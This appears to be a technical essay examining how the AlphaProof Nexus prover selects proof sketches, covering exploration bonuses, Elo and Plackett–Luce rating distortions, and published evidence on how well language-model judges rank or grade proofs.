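### What AlphaZero has that this rule lacks

The formula comes from game-playing programs. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) traces it to a 2011 paper by Christopher Rosin and gives the bonus used by AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, as

```text
bonus = c × P × √(total visits) / (visits to this move + 1)
```

The extra factor P is the prior, the probability that a trained neural network assigns to a move before the search has explored it. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained the chess network on 44 million games that AlphaZero played against itself. Most legal moves in a chess position are bad, and a low P stops the search from wasting time on them. AlphaZero convincingly beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while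 examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

AlphaProof Nexus doesn't use a learned prior in its rule, despite the "Predictor" in the rule's name, so two sketches on the shortlist with the same number of visits always get the same bonus. A learned prior would be hard to obtain because a search on an open problem doesn't produce millions of finished proofs to learn from.

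Other ways of setting the prior take less computation than ratings. *Aristotle* (2025) describes another Lean prover, which samples possible next steps from a language model and uses the frequency of each step as its prior. TTT-Discover, one of the program-search methods compared in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026), gives a larger prior to programs with higher scores. The 64-sketch limit in AlphaProof Nexus is a cruder version of the same idea, since it in effect gives every sketch on the shortlist a prior of 1 and all others a prior of 0.

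AlphaZero's value for a move is an average over the positions the search reached after it, so a move that looked good at first loses value if it keeps leading to bad positions. In TTT-Discover, a program's value depends on the best score among its descendants. In AlphaProof Nexus, a sketch's rating depends on how raters rank the sketch itself. If 20 episodes start from a sketch and none makes progress, its bonus shrinks, but nothing in the rule lowers its rating. This seems to discard useful information, because repeated failure is some evidence that the sketch's remaining gaps are very hard to prove or false.

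ERA, a Google system that writes scientific software and tests it against a measured score, is more similar to AlphaProof Nexus than AlphaZero is. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. They gave every candidate the same prior, 1 divided by the number of candidates, and found that c = 1 worked well. With 64 candidates, this multiplies the bonus by 1/64, or about 0.016. AlphaProof Nexus uses a multiplier of 0.2, about 13 times as large, so for the same visit counts it gives much more weight to exploration within its shortlist.

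ERA and AlphaProof Nexus also count visits differently. When ERA creates a new program, it adds a visit to each of the program's ancestors, which lowers the bonus for all of them. AlphaProof Nexus counts visits to each sketch separately, so a lightly edited copy of a heavily visited parent starts from zero. Tsoukalas and colleagues intend the bonus to stop the search from collapsing into a single line of descent, but it may not do so if that line keeps producing highly rated near-copies, because each one starts with a full bonus.

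### What normalisation does to small differences

Some rescaling of the ratings is necessary. In raw Elo points, a difference of 40 would overwhelm a bonus of 2, and the controller would almost always choose the top sketch. Tsoukalas and colleagues give the range, 0 to 1, but not the formula. The most likely choice is min–max normalisation:

```text
q = (rating − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating)
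```

AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, handles game scores this way (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019). Atari scores, like Elo ratings, have no fixed upper limit, so MuZero uses the lowest and highest values it has found so far.

Min–max normalisation keeps the relative spacing of the ratings but discards their overall spread. If the three sketches in the example prompt were the whole shortlist, they would get the same values of q as three sketches that were much further apart:

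| Ratings | Values of q | Chance that the top sketch beats the bottom one |
|---|---|---|
| 1480, 1505, 1520 | 0, 0.625, 1 | 0.56 |
| 1100, 1350, 1500 | 0, 0.625, 1 | 0.91 |

The selection rule treats the two rows identically, even though the raters have barely distinguished the sketches in the first and have a clear preference in the second. If all 64 sketches in the earlier example of 3,000 visits were within 40 points of each other, the highest-rated would still get about 57 times as many visits as the lowest-rated. New matches would probably reorder such close ratings long before the 3,000 visits were finished, which would spread the visits more evenly. The problem could still become common late in a search, when the shortlist may consist largely of edited copies of a few good sketches.

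*Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes that min–max normalisation can make a search concentrate more on the current favourites when the highest and lowest values are very similar. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) addresses this by setting a minimum for the denominator. If AlphaProof Nexus used a minimum of, say, 400 points, the ratings 1480, 1505 and 1520 would become 0, 0.0625 and 0.1. The choice among these sketches would then depend mostly on visits, which seems right when their ratings are so close.

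An unusually high rating causes the opposite problem. If one sketch has a rating of 1900 and all the others are between 1480 and 1520, the others have values of q between 0 and about 0.1, so the differences among them have little effect on which one is chosen. A sketch that has never lost a comparison could easily have such a high rating. Aygün and colleagues avoided such distortions by using each candidate's rank instead of its raw score. Ranks would not help with near-ties, though, because the top and bottom of a list are equally far apart in rank however similar the sketches are.

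### Good ideas outside the top 64

The limit has no effect until the database holds more than 64 sketches. Tsoukalas and colleagues used 10 provers per attempt when they compared the agents, and with that many, the database reaches this size after about six or seven episodes per prover. On the Erdős problems the agent could run for up to 3,000 episodes, so by the end all the parents might come from about the top 2 percent of the database.

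The exploration bonus doesn't help a sketch outside the shortlist, even one with no visits. This is a particular risk for new approaches, because the first draft of a good idea may be crude and has to compete with sketches that provers have already refined many times. The raters are told to reward variety and to value a sound strategy over a file with few gaps, which partly addresses this risk.

Bad luck can also exclude a good sketch. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a sketch that is as strong as each of the six others in its first match has a 1 in 7 chance of coming last. If it is twice as strong as each of them, the chance is still 1 in 28. Raters can correct a low rating in later matches, but a sketch with a low estimated strength rarely gets another match, because the matchmaking favours sketches that are probably strong or whose strength is highly uncertain. The rating needed to reach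 the shortlist also tends to rise as provers add better sketches.

Another prover may still think of the same idea, perhaps after being told to try something completely new. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the limit only for parents, so the sketch may also reappear as one of the two inspiration sketches if the controller draws these from the whole database.

ERA has no such limit, and any earlier program can become a parent again. Aygün and colleagues think ERA did better than a rival system, AIDE, on a set of 16 data-science competitions because it can go back when a line of work stalls. The case for keeping low-ranked candidates is arguably stronger in proof search, because a low rating in AlphaProof Nexus may only mean that a rater misjudged the sketch, whereas ERA gives low scores to programs that performed badly on a test.

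But if AlphaProof Nexus removed the limit and kept c at 0.2, any unvisited sketch in the database would take priority over all the visited ones after the first 100 visits. Since most episodes add a new sketch, the provers would spend nearly all their time on the newest sketches, and the ratings would hardly matter. A version without the limit would need a much smaller bonus, as in ERA. FunSearch's islands are another option, because a new approach there competes at first only with the programs on its own island, rather than with the best sketches from the whole search as in AlphaProof Nexus.

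## When does an Elo rating misstate what the raters judged?

The controller treats each rating as a summary of the raters' opinion of a sketch, but that summary can mislead even when every ranking is sound. The Plackett–Luce model gives each sketch a single strength, which can't represent some patterns of preference. The prior and the choice of matches can also distort the ratings. Errors in the rankings themselves, such as favouring whichever sketch comes first in the prompt, are a separate problem.

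### Preferences that form a cycle

Raters in AlphaProof Nexus judge how clear a sketch's strategy is, how plausible its gaps are and how novel its approach is. Suppose three sketches compare as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A | B | C |
| Plausibility | B | C | A |
| Novelty | C | A | B |

Suppose sketch A is better than sketch B on two of three criteria, B is better than sketch C on two, and C is better than A on two. A rater who prefers the sketch that wins on more criteria will then have non-transitive preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

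The cycle can't appear in a single match, because the rater has to put the sketches in some order. If the rater gives most weight to a different criterion each time, the three orders in the table come up equally often. Each sketch then comes first, second and third equally often, so the model gives all three the same strength and predicts that A will rank above B half the time, when A actually does so two times out of three. Equal ratings are reasonable here, since there is no reason to put any one of the three first, but raters who ordered the sketches at random would produce the same ratings.

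Cycles occur in practice. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models, both now old, compare three language models' answers to the same instruction, two at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4 to 8 percent of instructions, and those of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21 to 23 percent. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when the three answering models were about equally good. The top sketches of a long search are probably usually about equally good too.

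When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 models they ranked. A proof search can't average this way because all its sketches address the same theorem. Repeated matches even out a rater's random variation, but a stable cycle persists. Some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles seem to have been stable, since they occurred even where swapping the order of the answers didn't change its preference.

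Averages can also hide a few very bad cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 percent of all groups of three summaries formed a cycle. Yet between 33 and 67 percent of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. For one document and one judge, 30 percent of the groups formed a cycle, more than the 25 percent expected from coin tosses.

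Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing the fewest preferences needed to remove all cycles. The repaired rankings didn't consistently agree better with human judgements than Bradley–Terry ratings did. So when cycles are rare, the standard model seems to lose little by ignoring them.

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models rank households for housing and patients for emergency care. The share of groups of three that formed cycles stayed about the same as the number of cases grew. This is weaker evidence against a Bradley–Terry model than it appears, because the model's prediction depends on where the added cases fall. If they extend the scale at even intervals, most groups of three become easy to order, and the share of cycles should fall roughly in proportion to 1/n² for n cases. If they fall within the same range of quality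 as the old ones, the share should stay constant. A database full of edited sketches probably resembles the second situation.

*BlitzRank* (2026) describes a method for ranking documents that also compares several items at once, but treats items in a cycle as tied. This avoids imposing an arbitrary order on them, though one careless ranking could tie many sketches together.

### The majority's favourite can come second

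Even without a cycle, the highest rating may not go to the sketch that most raters prefer. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, give an example with five rankings of three candidates:

```text
2 rankings:  A, B, C
3 rankings:  C, A, B
```

C is above A in three of the five rankings and above B in three of the five, so C is the Condorcet winner, the candidate that beats each of the others by a majority. But Elo puts A first, because A is above B in all five rankings and so wins 7 of its 10 pairwise comparisons, while C wins 6 of 10.

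The Plackett–Luce model does the same. Fitted by maximum likelihood, it gives A, C and B relative strengths of 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15, which puts A about 85 Elo points ahead of C. It predicts that C will rank above A 38 percent of the time, but C did so in 60 percent of the rankings.

This isn't clearly a mistake. A never comes last, while two of the five rankings put C last, perhaps because those raters noticed a flaw. But a search needs only one sketch to succeed, so a sketch that divides the raters may deserve more attention than one they all consider fairly good.

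Lanctot and colleagues propose choosing the ratings that contradict as few of the observed pairwise orders as possible, using a smooth approximation to make the problem easier to solve. They proved that any Condorcet winner gets the highest possible rating in the best solution. They tested the method on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, so each result was a ranking of seven, as in AlphaProof Nexus. On games held back for testing, their best result was an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8.34 for Elo and 10.5 for guessing. The improvement is small, so Elo's failure to put Condorcet winners first may matter little in practice, at least with data this sparse.

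### Near-copies in the same match

In the example with five rankings, B always comes directly below A, as it would if it were a slightly worse copy of A. Without B, C would beat A three to two and be rated about 70 points higher. With B included, A is rated about 85 points higher than C. Adding B therefore raises A by about 155 points relative to C, although every rater still ranks A and C in the same order as before.

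The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the odds of one sketch ranking above another equal the ratio of their strengths, whatever else is in the match. In the race described earlier, this means that each sketch's finishing time is independent of the others. This is implausible for two sketches that differ by only a few lines, because a rater will probably put both near the top or both near the bottom, depending on how it judges the idea they share.

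Suppose each match contains one sketch with a new idea and six near-copies of an older sketch, and that raters are evenly divided between the two ideas. The new sketch comes first in half the matches and last in the other half, so it beats each copy half the time, and a fair rating would put it level with them. But if the copies have equal strengths, maximum likelihood gives the new sketch 0.48 times the strength of each copy, or a rating about 127 points lower.

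This happens because the fit doesn't treat first and last place symmetrically. If all seven strengths start out equal to 1, coming first pushes the new sketch's estimate up by 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. Coming last pushes it down by 1/7 + 1/6 + … + 1/2, or about 1.59, because the model counts a separate defeat at each of the six places above it. But the rater made essentially one judgement, that the older idea was better.

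AlphaProof Nexus will probably produce such matches, because its matchmaking will often pick a good parent together with its newest edited copies. In both examples, the distortion favours the idea with more copies and could push the search towards a single line of descent.

The raters' instruction to value novelty could have the opposite effect. If a rater judges novelty relative to the rest of the match, a new idea will look more original beside six copies of an old one than beside its own copies. This may be good judgement, but it makes the odds of one sketch beating another depend on the other five in the match. Allowing only one sketch from each line of descent into a match would reduce both effects, though it would make close relatives harder to compare.

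### Sketches that have never lost

The infinite average strength of undefeated sketches, mentioned earlier, is a different problem. It comes from the prior and arises even if the Plackett–Luce model describes the raters perfectly. To see why, average the two-layer prior over r, which gives the density of λ itself:

```text
p(λ) = ∫₀^∞ r e^(−rλ) × e^(−r) dr = 1 / (1 + λ)²
```

To find the mean, multiply by λ and integrate up to some limit M:

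```text
∫₀^M λ / (1 + λ)² dλ = ln(1 + M) − M / (1 + M)
```

This grows without limit as M increases, so the prior mean is infinite.

Now suppose the sketch has come first in every match it has played. In match j, let sⱼ be the total strength of the other sketches. The probability of first place is λ/(λ + sⱼ), and the rest of the ranking doesn't involve λ, because the sketch has already left the race. After m matches, the posterior density is therefore proportional to

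```text
λ / (λ + s₁) × … × λ / (λ + sₘ) × 1 / (1 + λ)²
```

As λ grows, each of the first m factors approaches 1. For large λ, the density falls off like 1/λ², as the prior does, so the posterior mean is still infinite, no matter how many wins the sketch has. This holds whatever the strengths of the other sketches, so uncertainty about them doesn't change it.

A defeat makes the mean of a sketch's strength λ finite. If another sketch, of strength μ, takes a place before this one has been placed, the likelihood gains a factor of μ divided by a total that includes λ. For large λ, that factor shrinks like 1/λ, so the density falls off like 1/λ³, which is fast enough for the mean to converge.

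A few huge draws can dominate the average and make the reported rating far too high. If the draws were independent, a sketch with no matches would get a rating above 1,700 in about one fit in ten. If the sketch then won its first match, against six sketches with known strengths of 1 (a rating of 1,200), the formula would typically rate it at about 1,810, although its posterior median would be about 1,475. Draws from a Gibbs sampler are correlated, which would tend to lower these typical figures a little and make them less stable.

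All this follows from the published formulas, though Tsoukalas and colleagues don't discuss it. The same heavy tail affects the matchmaking, which fills spare places with the sketches that have the highest posterior variance. With the other strengths held fixed, a sketch's variance is infinite until it has at least two defeats, counting one each time another sketch finishes ahead of it. Until then, the computed variance also depends on a few extreme samples.

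The effect is usually brief for any one sketch, because a sketch with a 50% chance of winning each match has only a 1 in 8 chance of being undefeated after three. Averaging the logarithms of the draws, instead of taking the logarithm of their average, would solve the problem. The mean of log λ is exactly zero under this prior, so a sketch with no matches would start at about 1200.

### What adaptive matching does to the scale

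AlphaProof Nexus uses earlier results to decide which sketches to compare next. Researchers in education have studied a similar practice, adaptive comparative judgement. Judges repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of student work, and a statistical model places all the work on one scale. The software tends to pair pieces of similar estimated quality because close comparisons provide more information. The usual measure of success is a reliability coefficient, which estimates how much of the variation on the scale reflects real differences in quality.

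Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate this coefficient. It could exceed 0.8 even when the data were random.

Suppose the judges choose between essays by tossing coins. Half the essays win in the first round, and the software then pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. After several rounds, a few essays have beaten opponents that had themselves won, so the model rates them far above the essays at the bottom, even though the two groups have hardly ever been compared. Random pairing would compare them more often, and the lucky essays would lose about half of those comparisons.

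The bias affects the estimated strengths as well as the coefficient. According to *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024), adaptive pairing can greatly increase the bias of maximum likelihood estimates and may change the order of the items. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* notes that the coefficient may also be too high when judges have different ideas of quality.

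Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, reports that two teams of judges assessed the same real essays with a reliability of 0.95, but their rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics, the teams' rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87. In later simulations, reliability was inflated most in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. The software's developers recommended leaving a gap of at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits (about 260 to 430 Elo points) between paired items and running at least 12 to 15 rounds. The original software had aimed for a gap of about 116 Elo points.

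Only part of this applies to proof sketches. The search doesn't depend on a reliability coefficient, and AlphaProof Nexus uses a Bayesian fit instead of maximum likelihood. Its matchmaking depends only on earlier results, so if the model and prior are right, the posterior is correct however the matches were chosen. The matchmaking also reserves places for sketches with uncertain ratings, so strong and weak sketches probably meet more often than they would if it paired sketches with similar ratings.

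Cycles and near-copies both violate the Elo model, and the ratings then depend on which matches took place. Lanctot and colleagues simulated contests between four players and found that Elo recovered the true order about as well as their own method when line-ups were random. Elo did worse when players mostly faced others of similar skill.

A wide spread of ratings is therefore poor evidence that raters can tell the sketches apart. A better test, which was used with the essays, is to have a second set of raters judge the same sketches in fresh matches and compare the results. Counting cycles can't replace this test. On all four datasets that Pokharel and colleagues used, a Llama model had the fewest cycles, but a Qwen model's rankings were the most consistent between runs. Even perfect agreement would show only that the ratings are repeatable, because two runs of the same rater can make the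 same mistakes.

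## How well do language models judge proofs, and does comparing beat grading?

Repeatable ratings can still be wrong, so researchers need an outside reference to check them against. For proofs, this is usually the verdicts of human experts. Several groups have compared language models' judgments with such verdicts. In some experiments the model, usually called the judge, grades one proof at a time. In others it chooses between proofs, as the raters in AlphaProof Nexus do.

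### Arguments for comparing and for grading

A judge that grades proofs needs a fixed standard, but the wording of the prompt can shift that standard substantially. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested a small open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, on 204 competition proofs in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. With a general-purpose prompt, the model accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18 percent of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a prompt requiring rigorous justification of every step, that figure rose to 58 percent, but the model rejected 13 percent of the correct proofs. Comparisons should suffer less from this problem, because a judge's leniency applies to both proofs.

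Grades also produce ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67 percent of pairs of responses had identical scores, and in 99 percent of cases the top-scoring response tied with at least one other. GPT-5 then judged 7,000 pairs, first scoring each response separately from 0 to 100 and then choosing between the two, with ties allowed. When comparing, it almost always picked a winner, and its choices were considerably more reliable than its scores. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that earlier research on judging text also found comparisons more stable than scores and closer to human opinion.

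Another common argument for comparing proofs is that scores are hard to calibrate across problems. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compares proofs in pairs for this reason, since a calculation that looks heavy for one problem may be unavoidable for another. The argument matters less in a proof search, where all the sketches address the same theorem.

The usual argument for grading is that it takes fewer model calls: n calls for n proofs, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, or 499,500 for a database of 1,000 sketches. *SCAN* (2025), which presents a method for evaluating language models, avoids pairwise judging for this reason, though it acknowledges that pairwise judging is typically more reliable. But AlphaProof Nexus doesn't need to compare every pair, because its statistical model can relate sketches that were never compared directly. A rater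 has to read seven sketches for each match, about as much reading as grading seven. If every sketch needs about the same number of matches, the total reading grows in proportion to the number of sketches, as it does with grading.

The better argument for grades is that they can show that every candidate is bad, which Elo ratings can't do because they are only relative. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that marking students' work and training models both depend on absolute judgements. A proof search could also use grades to decide when to stop spending money on a problem.

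### Choosing the best of several proofs

Researchers can test comparing and grading directly by generating several proofs of the same problem, having a judge choose one, and asking human experts whether the choice was good.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote in ordinary language for 1,010 problems, mostly from school olympiads. Thirteen people who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad, or reached the final stages of selection for it, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. When two judges marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4 percent of the time, which implies that each had an error rate of about 5 percent.

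For the selection test, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs of each problem and then chose between its own proofs in four ways:

| Method | How o4-mini chose | Calls for eight proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Judged each proof correct or incorrect and took any it accepted | 8 |
| Grades | Scored each proof from 0 to 7 and took the highest | 8 |
| Knockout | Compared two proofs at a time, with the winner going through | 7 |
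| Round robin | Compared every pair and took the highest Bradley–Terry rating | 28 |

Without selection, 26 percent of the proofs were correct. The standard methods raised this to 36 percent and ranking to 47 percent. The round robin is the closest of the four methods to AlphaProof Nexus, since it also turns comparisons into ratings with a statistical model. It made three and a half times as many calls as grading, so some of its advantage could have come from the extra computation. But the knockout made no more calls than grading, and it finished only about 3 points behind the round robin on the 60 problems for which people had marked all eight proofs. On those problems, the ranking methods beat the other two by about 10 points. Grading stopped improving at five proofs to choose from, while ranking continued to improve up to eight.

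Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their system, ProofGrader, grades proofs from 0 to 7, as olympiads do. It runs OpenAI's o3 five times on each proof and takes the median grade. o3 also gets a reference solution and a marking scheme that lists the points for each step. For one problem about polynomials, the scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for showing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero and 2 for the final lemma.

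Five experts with olympiad or similar experience graded 435 proofs of 145 problems. When more than one expert graded a proof, their grades were within a point of each other 87.5 percent of the time. ProofGrader's grades differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average.

The selection test used 29 problems from 2025, with 16 proofs of each by o3. The proofs ProofGrader chose had an average expert grade of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a pass-or-fail judge. Choosing the best proof every time would have given 4.62, so ProofGrader closed about 78 percent of the gap between the pass-or-fail judge and perfect selection. It also beat both a knockout and a tournament that compared all 120 pairs of proofs for each problem.

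This is strong evidence for grading when a solution is already known, but an open conjecture has no reference solution or reliable marking scheme. Ma and colleagues also tested single runs of several judges without either. The table shows each judge's average error in points and its rank agreement with the experts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Judge | Average error with help | Average error without | Rank agreement with help | Rank agreement without |
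|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.68 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.71 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 2.11 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 2.84 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

Without help, o3's average error rose by about three quarters, but its ordering of the proofs got only slightly worse. It overrated bad proofs the most, giving those worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. Ma and colleagues suggest that a judge without a marking scheme struggles to tell how much progress a proof has made. For research problems, a strong judge's ranking may therefore be more trustworthy than its grades. A weaker judge may both rank and grade badly, as DeepSeek-R1 nearly did. But the rank agreement figures are rough, because each problem had only three proofs to rank.

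Mahdavi and colleagues tried to explain why the two studies disagreed. They took the selection problems from both and used two newer open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, to choose between the proofs. They graded by averaging 32 judgements of each proof, and compared by running a tournament of all pairs. Across eight repetitions, neither method was consistently better, and the results depended on the model and the set of problems. Reference solutions and marking schemes didn't improve selection, and they made Qwen3-235B worse.

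These datasets are too small to settle whether comparing proofs beats grading them. With 29 problems, a single different choice changes the accuracy by more than 3 points, and only 14 of the 29 had any correct proof to find. Comparison does need fewer calls when there are few proofs. Grading 16 proofs with 32 judgements each takes 512 calls, while a full tournament takes 120. For eight proofs, the numbers are 256 and 28. The two methods need the same number of calls at 65 proofs, and beyond that the tournament needs more.

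For larger sets, Mahdavi and colleagues propose a hybrid in which a knockout first narrows the field using little computation, and repeated grading then decides between the survivors. In one experiment, they started with 256 proofs, kept 16 and graded each of those 32 times. This took 240 comparisons and 512 grades, or 752 calls in total. Grading every proof 32 times would have taken 8,192 calls, and comparing every pair 32,640. On a problem from the 2025 USA olympiad that GPT-OSS-120B could only just solve, the hybrid chose a correct proof half the time, while a baseline that used much less computation never did. This result covers only one problem, but the hybrid also did at least as well as a knockout alone on questions with a checkable final answer.

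AlphaProof Nexus could similarly keep ranking sketches and occasionally grade the highest-rated ones. The grades would give some indication of whether any sketch was worth developing, but they might be too high, since o3 graded bad proofs generously when it had no marking scheme.

All these experiments compared proofs in pairs, while a rater in AlphaProof Nexus ranks seven sketches in one call. Ranking seven may be harder, because the rater has to consider several long files at once and may read some less carefully. But it also gives the rater more context for judging what a good attempt at the theorem looks like.

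### Judging Lean code

The proofs in those studies were in ordinary language. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested judges on Lean code, using 218 theorems and definitions submitted to Mathlib. For each one, judges scored the first version, which reviewers had sent back for revision, and the version the reviewers eventually accepted. A judge counted as agreeing with the reviewers if it gave the accepted version the higher score.

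Although the test uses pairs, the judges graded each version separately, without knowing that another existed. They scored it from 1 to 10 on five criteria: use of existing library results, use of automation, clarity of structure, quality of the statement and fit with Mathlib's conventions. They could also search Mathlib, with up to 20 tool calls. In one case, the first version rebuilt a result that Mathlib already had, and the accepted version replaced it with a single line. A judge found the existing result and marked the first version down.

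| Judge | Agreement with reviewers | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% | $1.39 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | $0.19 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 70.2% | $0.14 |
| Inkling Small | 69.3% | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.7% | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.5% | $0.03 |

Guessing would give 50 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 may have had an advantage, since Caldwell also used it to select submissions whose two versions differed significantly. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a later model in the same line as the raters in AlphaProof Nexus, came second at about an eighth of the cost. This is encouraging for using cheap raters.

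When Caldwell reran the judges on the same pairs, between a fifth and nearly half of the verdicts changed. Much of this could be random error. A judge with a 63.5 percent chance of being right on every pair, independently each time, would change its verdict on about 46 percent of pairs when rerun. If so, the repeated matches in AlphaProof Nexus would help a good deal, except on pairs that a judge gets wrong every time.

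Both versions in each pair were usable Lean code, so ProofJudge measures agreement about quality, not about correctness or progress towards a proof. A Mathlib reviewer would rightly object to a sketch that clumsily reproves a library result, but that sketch could still be the one that leads to a proof.

### When mathematicians compare proofs

Mathematicians can also make reliable comparisons of this kind. Davies, Alcock and Jones had experts compare students' summaries of a proof, using comparative judgement, the method described earlier for essays. They concluded that the resulting scores could be a valid and reliable measure of the summaries' quality. The highest-scoring summaries mentioned the proof's logical structure and explained how it reached a contradiction. In *What do mathematicians mean by proof?* (2021), the same researchers had mathematicians compare pairs from 175 answers to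 that question, written by students and other mathematicians.

In a third study, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians to compare several complete proofs of the same proposition by how well they explained it. Agreement among the mathematicians was extremely high, although their choices sometimes contradicted claims made in the literature on mathematical explanation about certain types of proof.

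These results suggest that experts share a sense of what makes a mathematical argument good, even without a marking scheme. They also suggest that a clear overall structure matters a lot, and this is one of the criteria raters use in AlphaProof Nexus. But mathematicians who agree about which of two proofs is more explanatory might still disagree about which of two unfinished approaches will work.

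### Position, length and self-preference

Language-model judges also respond to features unrelated to the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues used a simple rule to show how well such features predict correctness in the Open Proof Corpus. The rule marks a proof as incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it marks the proof as correct if the text contains three hyphens in a row, and incorrect if it doesn't. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, use three hyphens to separate sections. It judged 65 percent of the test proofs correctly, compared with 61 percent for GPT-4.1. A small classifier that used only a numerical summary of each text reached 75 percent. High accuracy on this dataset is therefore weaker evidence of mathematical understanding than it appears.

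The order in which a judge sees the candidates can also affect its verdict. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) swapped the two answers in the prompt on software tasks and found that judges often changed their verdicts. On code translation, even the best two methods chose correctly only about 65 percent of the time. Computer code is only a rough guide to Lean proofs, but a rater faces more positions when it ranks seven sketches than when it compares two. If the system shuffles the sketches for each match, position bias adds noise that evens out over many matches. Listing the current favourites first would help keep them on top if the rater prefers the first sketch it reads.

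Length bias is harder to assess, because measurements of it for proofs are scarce. Petrov and colleagues list a preference for long answers among the known faults of language-model judges. They also found that solutions to competition problems by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that writes the sketches in AlphaProof Nexus, were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary. Wordiness shouldn't affect the ranking if all the sketches share it. But sketches probably grow as provers work on them, so raters biased towards length would favour older lines of work over new ideas. This bias would be hard to distinguish from a correct judgement that the longer sketch had made more progress.

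Models tend to judge their own proofs less accurately than those of other models. In the Open Proof Corpus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 judged their own proofs correctly 79, 81 and 77 percent of the time, and each did better on the proofs of every other model. Qwen3-235B was the exception, with 84 percent on its own proofs. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in grades, even when the judges had marking schemes. Gemini 2.5 Pro overestimated its own proofs by 1.42 points on average but underestimated o3's by 0.09. DeepSeek-R1 overestimated its own by almost a point, while o3 slightly underestimated its own.

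In AlphaProof Nexus, one Gemini model rates sketches written by another. If the rater gave every sketch an extra 1.42 points, the ranking would stay the same, so comparison removes this kind of favouritism when all the candidates come from one model. But if both models tend to accept the same kind of false lemma, sketches that contain one will still be rated too highly. A rater from another company might catch more of these errors.

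*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* cites evidence that comparison can amplify a judge's biases, depending on the task and the prompt. If two sketches differ most obviously in style, a judge that has to choose between them may choose based on style.

### Can a weak rater judge a stronger prover?

The raters in AlphaProof Nexus run on Gemini 3.0 Flash, a cheaper model than the provers use. When Tsoukalas and colleagues built a basic agent on Flash, it proved none of the test problems, so the raters judge attempts at theorems that their own model couldn't prove in that setting.

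Checking an argument is often easier than finding one. o4-mini proved fewer than 20 percent of the problems it tried from the International Mathematical Olympiad's shortlist, but it judged about 84 percent of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus test set correctly. That set included easier problems, and marking every proof as incorrect would have scored 64 percent, so the gap between its proving and judging abilities is smaller than these figures suggest. A more useful comparison is between Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 82.7 percent as a judge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 85.4 percent. That difference is well within the margin of error, and running Flash on the whole set cost $87, compared with $135 for Pro.

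Ma and colleagues are less encouraging about weak judges. In their experiments, grading accuracy depended more on the model than on the marking scheme, and more on the marking scheme than on the wording of the instructions. Without any help, GPT-4o, the weakest of their six judges, overestimated proofs by an average of 2.6 points out of 7.

Even a judge that is stronger than the model writing the proofs can fail on hard problems. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs by the considerably weaker GPT-OSS-120B, all for the two hardest problems they used from the 2025 USA olympiad. GPT-5 accepted seven proofs, all of which had critical errors. Taking a majority vote of five judgements didn't fix this, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution.

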